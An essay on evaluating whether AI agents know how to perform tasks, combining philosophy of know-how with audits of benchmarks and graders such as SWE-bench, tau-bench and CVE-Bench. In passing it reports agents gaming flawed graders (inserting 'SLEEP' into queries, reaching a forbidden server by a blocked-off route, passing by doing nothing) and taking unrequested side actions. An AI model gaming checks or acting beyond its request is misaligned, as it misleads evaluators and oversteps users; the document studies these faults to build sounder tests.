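# Evaluating whether AI agents know how to perform tasks

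## What it means to know how to do a task

An AI agent is a language model together with the tools, instructions and control loop that let it act over many steps. Agents answer support tickets, repair software, search the web and fill in forms, and the people who build or buy them want to know beforehand which jobs to trust them with. They can test an agent by giving it a task and checking the result. It is harder to tell whether an agent that passes knows how to do the task, since it may have passed by luck, by having seen the same task in training, or by using a shortcut that will soon stop working. An agent can also describe a procedure perfectly and then fail to carry it out.

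*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sketches a test in which an agent handles an angry customer's request for a refund from a shop. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. Afterwards the shop's records must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

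If an agent passes a test on refunds, someone might say that it "knows how to do refunds". They might mean only that it managed this one, or that it would manage nearly every time, whatever the product. They might also mean that it could explain the policy to a new employee, or that it could still get the money back to the customer when the refund tool is down. They would probably also expect it to refuse refunds to people who have no right to one. An agent can easily meet some of these standards without meeting the others. For example, an agent that refunds everybody will pass any test in which all the customers deserve a refund.

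An agent's scaffold is everything in it apart from the model: the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A grader is the program, person or other model that decides whether the run succeeded. The refund test above has four graders. Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is what it has brought about. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

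A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that different teams can run on different agents to compare results. In τ-Bench, for example, one model plays the customer while the agent handles shop or airline requests. The score measures the model and its scaffold together. The same model may well do worse in a poorer scaffold, so "the model knows how to do refunds" is usually a loose way of describing what the two can do together.

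### Rules, swimmers and cigarettes

Philosophers have long debated what it means to know how to do something. Evaluators don't need most of this debate, but its examples are useful because most describe someone who passes an obvious test of know-how and still seems to lack it, which can also happen with an AI agent.

The modern debate starts with Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that knowing how to do something is just knowing facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells one of his cases. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him the rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts the rule and still doesn't see it, and the same could happen with every further rule the teacher adds. Ryle concluded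 that a grasp of a rule shows "in performances which conform to the rule, not in theoretical citations of it".

An agent can quote the thirty-day limit in a returns policy word for word and then refund a kettle bought a year ago. An evaluator who takes Ryle seriously will therefore have the agent process a refund, rather than accept a correct explanation of how to do it.

Watching performances isn't enough by itself to tell whether someone knows how to do something. Ryle gave the example of a clown who tumbles on purpose. The fall might look the same on film as a clumsy person's, but only the clown is using know-how. Similarly, one successful run may not show whether an AI agent knows how to do a task.

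Swimming poses a problem for intellectualists, who hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing facts. In the best-known version, from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. Suppose an instructor points at someone doing lengths and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but they may still drown if pushed into the pool.

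Stanley and Williamson's side replies that the beginner has the fact in the wrong form. To know how to swim, one must think of the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly the form that guides one's own movements, and pointing at a swimmer doesn't supply that. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it is just know-how under another name. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it cannot solve the problem. The most concrete defence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Carlotta Pavese's. She compares a practical representation to a computer program because it breaks the task into steps that the system can already execute.

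That comparison fits agents fairly well. "Verify the customer, check the policy, issue the refund" is an accurate description, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot turn "issue the refund" into a working call to the payment system. Both sides of the dispute agree that the beginner cannot swim, and on how to test this. A true description of a method, even one the agent accepts as true, is no evidence that the agent can use it.

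A person or an agent can also fail at a task despite knowing how to do it. Suppose a pianist loses her arms in an accident. Early intellectualists said that she still knows how to play, though she is no longer able to. Many of their opponents would say that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the means to exercise it. On either view, the fact that she can't play now is not evidence about her musicianship. Similarly, if an agent fails a task because its password for the payment system expired last night, the failure is mostly evidence about the password. Before counting a failure against an agent, the evaluator should check that the agent had what it needed.

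Katherine Hawley (2003) gives what is probably the most useful example. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she also taps on the cigarette pack without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but the tapping annoys him. Susie succeeds every time she tries to annoy Joe, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him. The usual explanation is that she can't annoy him intentionally, because the method she has in mind has no effect on him.

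Suppose Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by her tapping on the cigarette box. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't reveal her mistake, because she would succeed every time. Putting the cigarettes in a case she doesn't tap on would reveal it, because Joe would no longer be annoyed. Likewise, an agent may appear to close tickets by applying the policy when they close only because a default setting in the test shop approves anything under 100. The evaluator has to ask which part of the trajectory produced the success, then remove that part to check.

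Someone can arguably know how to do a task even if they were lucky to learn a method that works. *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity* (Yang, 2023) discusses a man called Bob who learns to change a light bulb from a book. The instructions he reads are right only because of a printing error, and all the other instructions in the book are wrong. But the method works and Bob can use it, so most people would say he knows how to change a bulb. If they are right, an evaluator need not care whether an agent learned its refund procedure from an official manual or a stray forum post. Susie's case is different because she needs to be lucky each time she succeeds.

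### When a model "tries"

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this approach to language models. They ask what makes it true that a model "can" pass a bar exam or write a phishing email, and take no position on whether models are agents in the philosophical sense. They set out three requirements using the example of a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

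One consideration is reliability, because the more reliably a model does a task, the better the evidence that it can do it. If Kevin correctly calls a single vase a forgery, we learn very little, because he may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks each token at random. With enough luck it would answer any question correctly, but nobody would credit it with any ability. The reliability required depends on the task. A single success may be alarming for a harmful capability, while an agent that handles refunds needs to succeed consistently. Consistency can be measured with pass^k, the probability that all of k runs at a task succeed.

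Another aim is to distinguish competence from performance. An expert may do badly in a dim room or with a headache without having lost any skill. Models are known to be similarly sensitive to their circumstances. Showing a model a few worked examples first, or having it write out its reasoning, can raise its scores sharply. The natural interpretation is that the better prompt drew out an ability the model already had, and that the earlier failures were due more to the prompt than to a lack of ability.

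The most important requirement here is that the success isn't a coincidence. Suppose Kevin labels vase after vase correctly as genuine or fake, in good light and bad. He could have seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or he could be sorting shabby vases from well-kept ones when all the shabby ones happen to be fakes. In either case, he can't detect forgeries. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that did well on benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three crude rules of thumb could largely account for its scores. One was to treat a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. When they tested BERT on examples they had written so that these rules give the wrong answer, its performance fell.

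Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability when there are some background conditions (a prompt, some settings, and so on) in which the following holds reliably across different instances of the task: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at doing the task, then the model succeeds. They call the "if" part "trying". They mean nothing about will or desire, only that "it was adding" predicts the model's behaviour better than "it was doing something else". The "if" repairs a more obvious definition, that a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it does the task reliably. That definition allows for Kevin's headache and rules out the lucky guess, but Kevin the memoriser also satisfies it.

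One behavioural test of whether a model knows how to do a task is whether its output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will answer 23 + 34 correctly. If it still answers 57 when asked for 24 + 34, it was repeating the number, not adding. A model that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 fails the second part of the test, because its answer is likely to change when "plus" replaces the + sign, even though the sum is the same.

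For refunds, the evaluator could move the purchase date outside the returns window, which should change the agent's decision from approval to refusal. An agent that refunds everybody would fail this test. The evaluator could also use a perturbation, which is a change to the wording, the environment or the tools that leaves the task itself the same. For example, rewriting the complaint in politer language should not change the decision.

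To find out whether a model has a capability, the evaluator generates many instances of the task and runs the model on them under several sets of conditions. The evaluator then discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, using a test for trying that was set in advance, and measures how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under any set of conditions, it has the capability.

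Evaluators should be wary of discarding the cases an agent didn't attempt. Suppose an agent receives 100 refund requests. It passes 40 straight to a human and attempts the other 60, getting 57 right. Its success rate is 95% on the requests it attempted and 57% on all requests. The higher figure is the better guide to what the agent can do, while the lower one is the rate the shop will get in practice. Harding and Sharadin accept that people often care about both, and suggest measuring separately how often a model tries. They also warn against relying heavily on the success rate among attempts when only a narrow range of attempts remains after the exclusions.

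The account has weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. Behaviour alone can't distinguish two processes that behave alike in every condition, so an evaluator may sometimes have to look inside the model. Some tasks also have no harmless rewording to try. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the text changes the task. And if training made a model never attempt hate speech under any prompt, the model might still satisfy "if it tried, it would succeed", although most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin could fix this by requiring that some action within the model's practical reach would lead to the result.

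They use "model" to mean the bare trained network and count everything around it as background conditions. But they regard this as largely a convention, and they allow that anything that stays fixed across all the tests may count as part of what is being tested. This broader definition suits agents, because a company that buys an agent also buys its scaffold and should test the two together. Changing the scaffold makes a new agent, and the old scores are only weak evidence of how it will perform.

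Kevin the memoriser could keep a job with an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. He would have an ability in that setting and no other, which wouldn't justify the broader claim that he detects forgeries. Some agents are surely in this position, and it may do no harm as long as the setting doesn't change.

Succeeding whenever one tries is not quite enough for know-how. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, but only because of a tapping whose effect she doesn't recognize. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, she has the ability to annoy him but doesn't know how to. The difference matters to an evaluator because an agent in Susie's position will fail when the tapping stops and won't know why. Know-how should therefore mean something a little stronger than capability. The agent must have a way of doing the task that it can use on purpose and that works reliably,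 not by coincidence.

### One recipe or all of them

Knowing how to do a task requires knowing only one way of doing it. If Mary can make pasta by one recipe, she knows how to make pasta, even if she doesn't know any other recipes. Linguists call this a mention-some reading, because one correct answer to "how could Mary make pasta?" is enough. A mention-all reading would require every correct answer.

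*Embedded interrogatives* (Roelofsen, Theiler and Aloni, 2014) defines different readings of "John knows who called". On the mention-some reading, John must know at least one true answer. On the weaker mention-all reading, he must know every true answer. On the stronger mention-all reading, he must also know that each false answer is false, so that he could go through a list of guests and say whether each one called.

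People switch easily between these readings in ordinary speech. Moyer and Syrett (2018) observe that the standard examples of mention-some are typically questions with "where", and those of mention-all are typically questions with "who". One shop is enough if you ask where to buy a newspaper, but if you ask who was at the meeting, you probably want to hear about everyone. "How" mostly behaves like "where", so Mary needs to know only one recipe.

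The standard for a test should depend on the test's purpose, not on English grammar. Under the mention-some standard, an agent knows how to do refunds if it has at least one correct method, such as paying the money back to the customer's card. That is enough for a shop where the card system never fails and a day's delay does no harm. But suppose that cards expire, some customers paid by bank transfer, and late refunds break the law. An agent with only one method would then leave some customers unpaid, so the shop wants it to have a fallback method, a second way to reach the goal when the first is unavailable or has failed.

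A mention-all standard can't be applied literally, because no one can list every way of returning money to a person, such as cash in an envelope or a cheque by courier. A workable version requires the agent to know every correct method that matters for the purpose. Someone has to list those methods before testing starts. Otherwise, evaluators will end up accepting whatever the agent happened to do.

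### Methods that don't work

Both standards count only correct methods. George (2013) argued in *Knowing‐‘wh’, Mention‐Some Readings, and Non‐Reducibility* that false beliefs about methods also matter. In the version of his example that Roelofsen and colleagues use, two shops in a city sell Italian newspapers, Newstopia and Cellulose City. A third, Paperworld, sells only stationery. Janna knows that Newstopia sells Italian newspapers and has no opinion about the other shops. Rupert knows about Newstopia too, but he is also convinced that Paperworld sells Italian newspapers. Janna knows where to buy an Italian newspaper, but George judged that Rupert does not, even though Rupert knows everything that Janna knows.

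George proposed adding a condition to the mention-some standard, so that the person must know at least one true answer and not believe any false ones. Yang states the same structure in a form that covers methods as well as places, with "this is a way to reach the goal" in place of "this shop sells them" from the newspaper case. The false-method condition applies this structure to agents. Under it, an agent that can refund a card correctly, but also accepts that marking the ticket "refunded" sends the money, would not know how to do refunds.

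Phillips and George tested whether people really use the word "know" this way. The figures here come from their 2016 handout, *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh*, which preceded a journal article, *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (2018). In the first experiment, 103 people read about Sue, who has a tip about where to buy an Italian newspaper. In one story, her only tip is correct. In the other, she has a correct tip and a false one, and believes both. Readers rated the sentence "Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper" from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average rating was 6.23 when all her beliefs were true and 4.88 when one was false.

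A larger experiment, with 989 people, added a story in which Sue has only a false tip. Agreement averaged 6.24 when she had only true beliefs, 4.24 when she had a mixture and 1.97 when she had only the false belief. Adding the false belief to true ones therefore lowered agreement considerably, but it stayed near the middle of the scale, well above the rating for the false belief alone. Other readers rated the sentence that Sue *doesn't* know, and in the mixed case they slightly disagreed on average, at 3.50.

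Phillips and George then tested other explanations of the effect. To check whether readers rate Sue lower because her knowledge has become less useful, they told 257 people about a local man, Bob, who in some of the stories shares no language with the woman looking for a newspaper. In those stories, his knowledge was of little use to her with or without a false belief mixed in, and readers' ratings of its usefulness did not differ significantly. Their ratings of whether he *knows* still dropped when he had the false belief, from 6.63 to 5.21. The false tip also does not seem to make readers doubt the true one. When the sentence was only that Sue knows *that* she can buy a paper at Newstopia, the false belief about the other shop made no significant difference (5.94 against 5.64).

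The last experiment poses a problem for George's original condition, which forbids any false belief. Sue now believes that three shops sell the paper, and the 171 readers learned that none, one, two or all three of these beliefs were false. Agreement fell with each additional false belief, and with two the average was 3.77, on the side of disagreement. Under George's condition, one false belief in a hundred would count the same as ninety-nine, but people don't seem to judge that way. Phillips and George suggest a weaker rule, under which *enough* of the places a person has in mind must be right, and the context determines how many that is.

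All of this concerns where to buy a newspaper, so applying it to refund procedures is an extrapolation. Yang also reports no consensus on whether knowledge of this kind needs the extra condition. But evaluators have a more practical reason to care about false methods, because an agent may use them. If an agent accepts three ways of issuing a refund, one of which doesn't work, and picks among them about equally often, roughly a third of its customers won't get their money. A test in which it happened to pick a working method would not reveal this. The softer rule seems about right when mistakes are minor and easy to spot, but George's strict version seems more sensible when one wrong refund means a lawsuit.

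### The questions an evaluation must answer

- What exactly is under test (which model, in which scaffold, with which tools and permissions), and what state of the world counts as success?
- Over the range of cases the agent will really meet, how often does it succeed?
- In the runs that count as evidence, was it attempting this task or doing something else that happened to give the same result?
- Which part of what it did produced the success, and does the success survive when the incidental parts change?
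- When it failed, did it lack a method, or did something stop it from using one?
- Is one working method enough for this purpose? If not, which others must it have?
- Which methods does it accept that don't work, and what happens if it uses one?

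## Writing the task and the check for success

A test item has five parts: the instruction the agent receives, the starting state of the world, the tools the agent may use, the condition for success, and the grader that checks this condition. A mistake in any of these parts will look like a strength or weakness of the agent.

### Building one item

In Anthropic's refund test, the instruction consists of the customer's complaint and the shop's policy, which must together include everything the grader will check. Test writers often break this rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a fault and changes the project's code, and then hidden tests run on the result. One task is to make a diagram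 tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that repairs the tool correctly but gives its function another name will fail. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer had repaired all three together.

The refund test starts from a shop database containing a customer, an order and a payment. This starting state should be identical in every run, so the evaluator should clear out whatever the last run left behind and avoid relying on anything that changes by itself. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, originally sent them to live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to those sites had broken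 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. The evaluator must also keep the answers and the test files out of the agent's reach.

When the agent should refuse a refund request, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so a database check can't distinguish an agent that reads the policy and politely declines from one that does nothing. The evaluator can't drop these cases, because they are needed to detect an agent that refunds everybody. The grader therefore needs other evidence, such as a lookup of the order and a message that gives the customer the right reason.

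The tools have to work, and the agent has to know which versions it has. Zhu and colleagues also recommend watching for limits on how often an agent may call an outside service, and stopping the evaluation when a service goes down. The tools also determine how much of the job the agent does itself. If the refund tool automatically blocks any purchase older than thirty days, the test can't show whether the agent knows about that limit.

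The success condition should describe what must actually have happened, in words that two people would apply in the same way. For a refund task, the condition might be that the right customer has received exactly one refund of the right amount, the agent verified their identity first, the ticket is resolved, and no other record has changed. The evaluator should write the grader only after writing this condition, because evaluators who start with the grader tend to test whatever is easy to check, such as whether the ticket is marked "refunded".

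### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in a test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench is an example of a failure of task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty messages therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, with access to the airline's rules, scored 35%.

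An early version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, had a problem with outcome validity. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5%.

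Zhu and colleagues turned the two questions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

### Kinds of grader

A final-state check compares the database, files or calendar after a run with what a correct run should leave. It takes few resources to run, it gives the same result every time, and an agent can't pass it by claiming to have done the work. But it doesn't cover how the agent reached that state. If the policy requires an identity check that leaves no record, an agent that skips the identity check gets the same result as one that carries it out.

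A final-state check also covers only what someone thought to compare. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks about unauthorised side effects. In one example, a user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11am, and the agent also sends new invitations to partners outside the company without being asked. A check of only the meeting's time would pass this run. But a grader that compares everything fails agents over a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request.

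Some final-state checks compare parts of the agent's own work with each other. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of long tasks across several desktop applications, reports that 76 of its 135 automatically extracted checks referred only to values computed during the run. An agent could add up an invoice wrongly, copy the wrong total into an email, and still pass. The study fixed this by replacing the run's intermediate values with known correct ones.

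Unit tests are small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. They suit software, where two correct solutions can look completely different. Tests can be too narrow, requiring a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`, or too wide, requiring things that aren't in the task description. They can also check too little. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes from each reference solution in a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks.

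A model acting as judge reads the run, or just the final answer, and scores it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can assess empathy or clarity, which a database comparison cannot, but its verdicts can be wrong or inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct wherever the answer key said "N/A". When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, its verdict on identical input changed in 72 of 500 tasks. In 47 tasks, it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

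Human experts can read a whole trajectory and notice things that a rubric leaves out, but they are slow. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs on four tool-use benchmarks, then compared the experts' conclusions with the official verdicts. The review took 89 hours of work, or about eleven minutes a run.

| Benchmark | Grader | Runs | Agreement with experts |
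|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 90% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge with a list of claims to look for | 89 | 87% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and simulator state | 200 | 80% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge with a newly generated rubric | 95 | 69% |

These figures show that both programs and model judges can be wrong about one run in five, or more. They don't show which kind of grader is more accurate, because the tasks differ and one of the four benchmarks ran with a different agent.

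Most of the grading errors on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, were rejections of good work. In one run, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights would cost in total. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because its message did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. (The audit calls this set "Retail", although the example is about flights.) The grader also passed some runs that should have failed. In one, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the database had not changed.

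LiveMCPBench's judge writes a new rubric for every task each time the benchmark runs, so an agent may face different criteria from one run to the next. Over 23 complete runs with the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread comes from the agent, which also behaved differently each time. Measuring the judge's contribution would require grading the same recorded runs repeatedly.

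Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend checking facts with programs first and using a model judge only for matters such as tone. The judge shouldn't be able to override a failed check. Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, works this way and agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, it was too strict. They were promoting their own product and tested it on their own tasks, so this isn't a fair comparison with the other four. Still, the design seems sensible for refunds, where an agent shouldn't pass for writing a warm, clear message if the money never arrived.

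Percentage agreement can flatter a grader. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 runs and a useless grader passes all 100. The two agree 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side passes a run. For the useless grader, both rates are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

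Zhang and colleagues used kappa to measure how well AI agents write graders, counting a missing verdict as an error. With the same model in seven ordinary coding scaffolds, kappa on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Veritas, their own scaffold for writing graders, reached 0.79. The machine-written graders erred mainly by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An evaluator can reasonably have a model draft a grader, but should test the draft before using it.

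### Full and partial credit

A grader can mark a task as pass or fail, or it can give credit for each part. This choice can greatly affect the score. On OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, one score of 20.6% counts only tasks that the agent completed in full, while a later score of 72.6% includes partial credit.

The gap between these numbers may not reflect any improvement, because a single agent could have produced both. If an agent fully completes 20.6% of tasks and earns an average of 65.5% of the credit on the rest, its partial score is 0.206 + 0.794 × 0.655, or about 72.6%. Conversely, an agent with a partial score of 72.6% could have a full-completion rate anywhere from zero to 72.6%. Measuring the progress between the two results requires the other score for at least one of them.

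Partial credit is useful during development because it shows where an agent gets stuck. It also helps distinguish between agents on tasks so long that almost none of them finish. But it is often a misleading measure of whether an agent knows how to do a task. If the refund test gives a quarter of the marks each for verifying the customer, paying the refund, sending a confirmation and closing the ticket, an agent that does everything except pay the refund gets 75%. That is probably worse for the customer than an agent that does nothing, because the confirmation could lead them to believe they are no longer owed money.

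It therefore makes sense to report both scores and to make some steps compulsory, so that an agent that doesn't make the payment fails the task even if it does everything else well.

### How often published tests are wrong

In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of an older benchmark meant to exclude faulty problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other faults.

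The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because errors were likely there. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not check the other 362. The selection also favours finding tests that reject good solutions, since these will turn up among the problems that a model keeps failing. Tests that accept bad solutions will mostly be among the problems it seems to solve, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found 26 problems with such tests in the set.

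If the 82 problems were strictly impossible, no agent could score above about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the remaining room for improvement was nearly all noise. Some models had also seen the solutions in training, which helped them pass tests that no one could have passed from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

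OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro led it to estimate that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with human supervisors then investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got neither review, so the true number could be higher.

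The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Some of these may have had tests so sparse that an incomplete solution passed. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. To pass the other broken tasks, the agent must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

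In the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an individual separately audited every task and judged 15–24% of them unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two results are roughly compatible.

The airline set of τ-bench is smaller and seems to have been worse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. All the agents were significantly more accurate on the sound tasks. They also looked better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. This is to be expected, because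 an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as failing. The agents' consistency from run to run did not reliably improve.

The same airline tasks therefore gave credit to an agent that did nothing and denied it to agents that were right. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in an average score, but that does little to help an evaluator who wants to know about a particular agent.

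An evaluator can look for contradictions in the answer key to tell a faulty task from a real failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for τ-bench in which the reviewer reads the airline's policy and examines what the agent did in a failed run. The benchmark is at fault if the answer key requires something stricter than the policy or relies on data that the tools never returned.

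### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even a sound test may check less than an employer wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap for software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed the code as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

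The maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these the second time. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted in 34% of tasks scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

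The maintainers objected that some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the original problem. Only the last two kinds of objection suggest that the agent didn't know how to repair the fault. An agent that ignores conventions may just need better instructions. METR similarly doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again.

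The study has other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, and the three projects supply only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR also assumed that any change that failed the tests would have failed human review. It checked this on 27 tasks and found just one in which the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found faulty tests in at least 82 tasks. Both findings could be right, since a test that would reject some correct solutions may still have correctly rejected the change it was given. But if wrongful rejections are more common than METR found in its small check, the true gap is narrower.

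An evaluator can check the success condition by showing a sample of passing runs to the people who would have to accept the work. If they reject many of the runs, the condition is missing something.

### Checks to run before use

Evaluators can find many of these faults before any agent takes the test, by giving the grader attempts that they already know to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this systematically. Adapted to the refund test, and with a check on human judgement added, their procedure looks like this:

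1. Run a reference solution, a correct refund written out in advance. It must pass.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. It must fail.
3. Run near-misses, such as a refund of the wrong amount or one that skips a required step. They must fail.
4. Run harmless variants, such as a correct refund in which the agent looks up the order twice. They must pass.
5. Delete one of the grader's checks. At least one of the wrong attempts should now pass, otherwise nothing was testing that check.
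6. Grade the same attempts three times. The verdicts must not change.
7. Have two experts judge the instruction and a sample of runs separately. They must agree on what counts as success.

Whenever a verdict is a surprise, someone has to work out whether the attempt or the grader is at fault.

Zhang and colleagues ran attempts of the first four kinds on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found no grading errors on 89 of them. On another 33, the grader correctly failed the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. An agent that got one detail wrong on these tasks passed about half the time. On the remaining 24, the correct solution made no change to the database, and doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of them. Zhu and colleagues had found the same fault in the original τ-bench.

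A reference solution can also fail because of the evaluator's setup. On Terminal-Bench, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' environment and produced no verdict on 10 more. They blamed the environment and excluded these tasks, on which an agent's failure would not have been evidence that it lacked the ability either.

*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written graders, included a task only if its tests detected every fault that the developers planted. It kept 222 tasks and excluded 45.

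Agreement between experts is the hardest check to interpret. There is little published data on how often two experts agree about whether an agent succeeded. In *CUADebug* (2026), two people independently diagnosed 204 failed computer-use runs. They named the same step as the root cause in 85.8% of cases and the same broad category of error in 94.6%. But they already knew that every run had failed, so these figures don't measure agreement about success. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. It probably helps for experts to form a view from the task itself before seeing anyone else's analysis, as OpenAI's engineers did for SWE-bench Pro.

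Models can help find faults in graders, as long as someone checks what they report by running the graders. Zhang and colleagues had an AI auditor read the graders for 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers built counterexamples for 70 of these and ran them against the real graders. This confirmed 36 defects and refuted 2. One counterexample failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive.

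All of these checks use attempts that the evaluator or a model thought of, and real agents will do things that neither expected. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot with real agents and looking closely at odd results, such as failures on easy tasks or successes on hard ones. While revising CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack, which requires tricking a website into contacting a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server directly, without tricking the website. After the developers blocked that route, success rates dropped by 10%.

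## Deciding what a success or a failure shows

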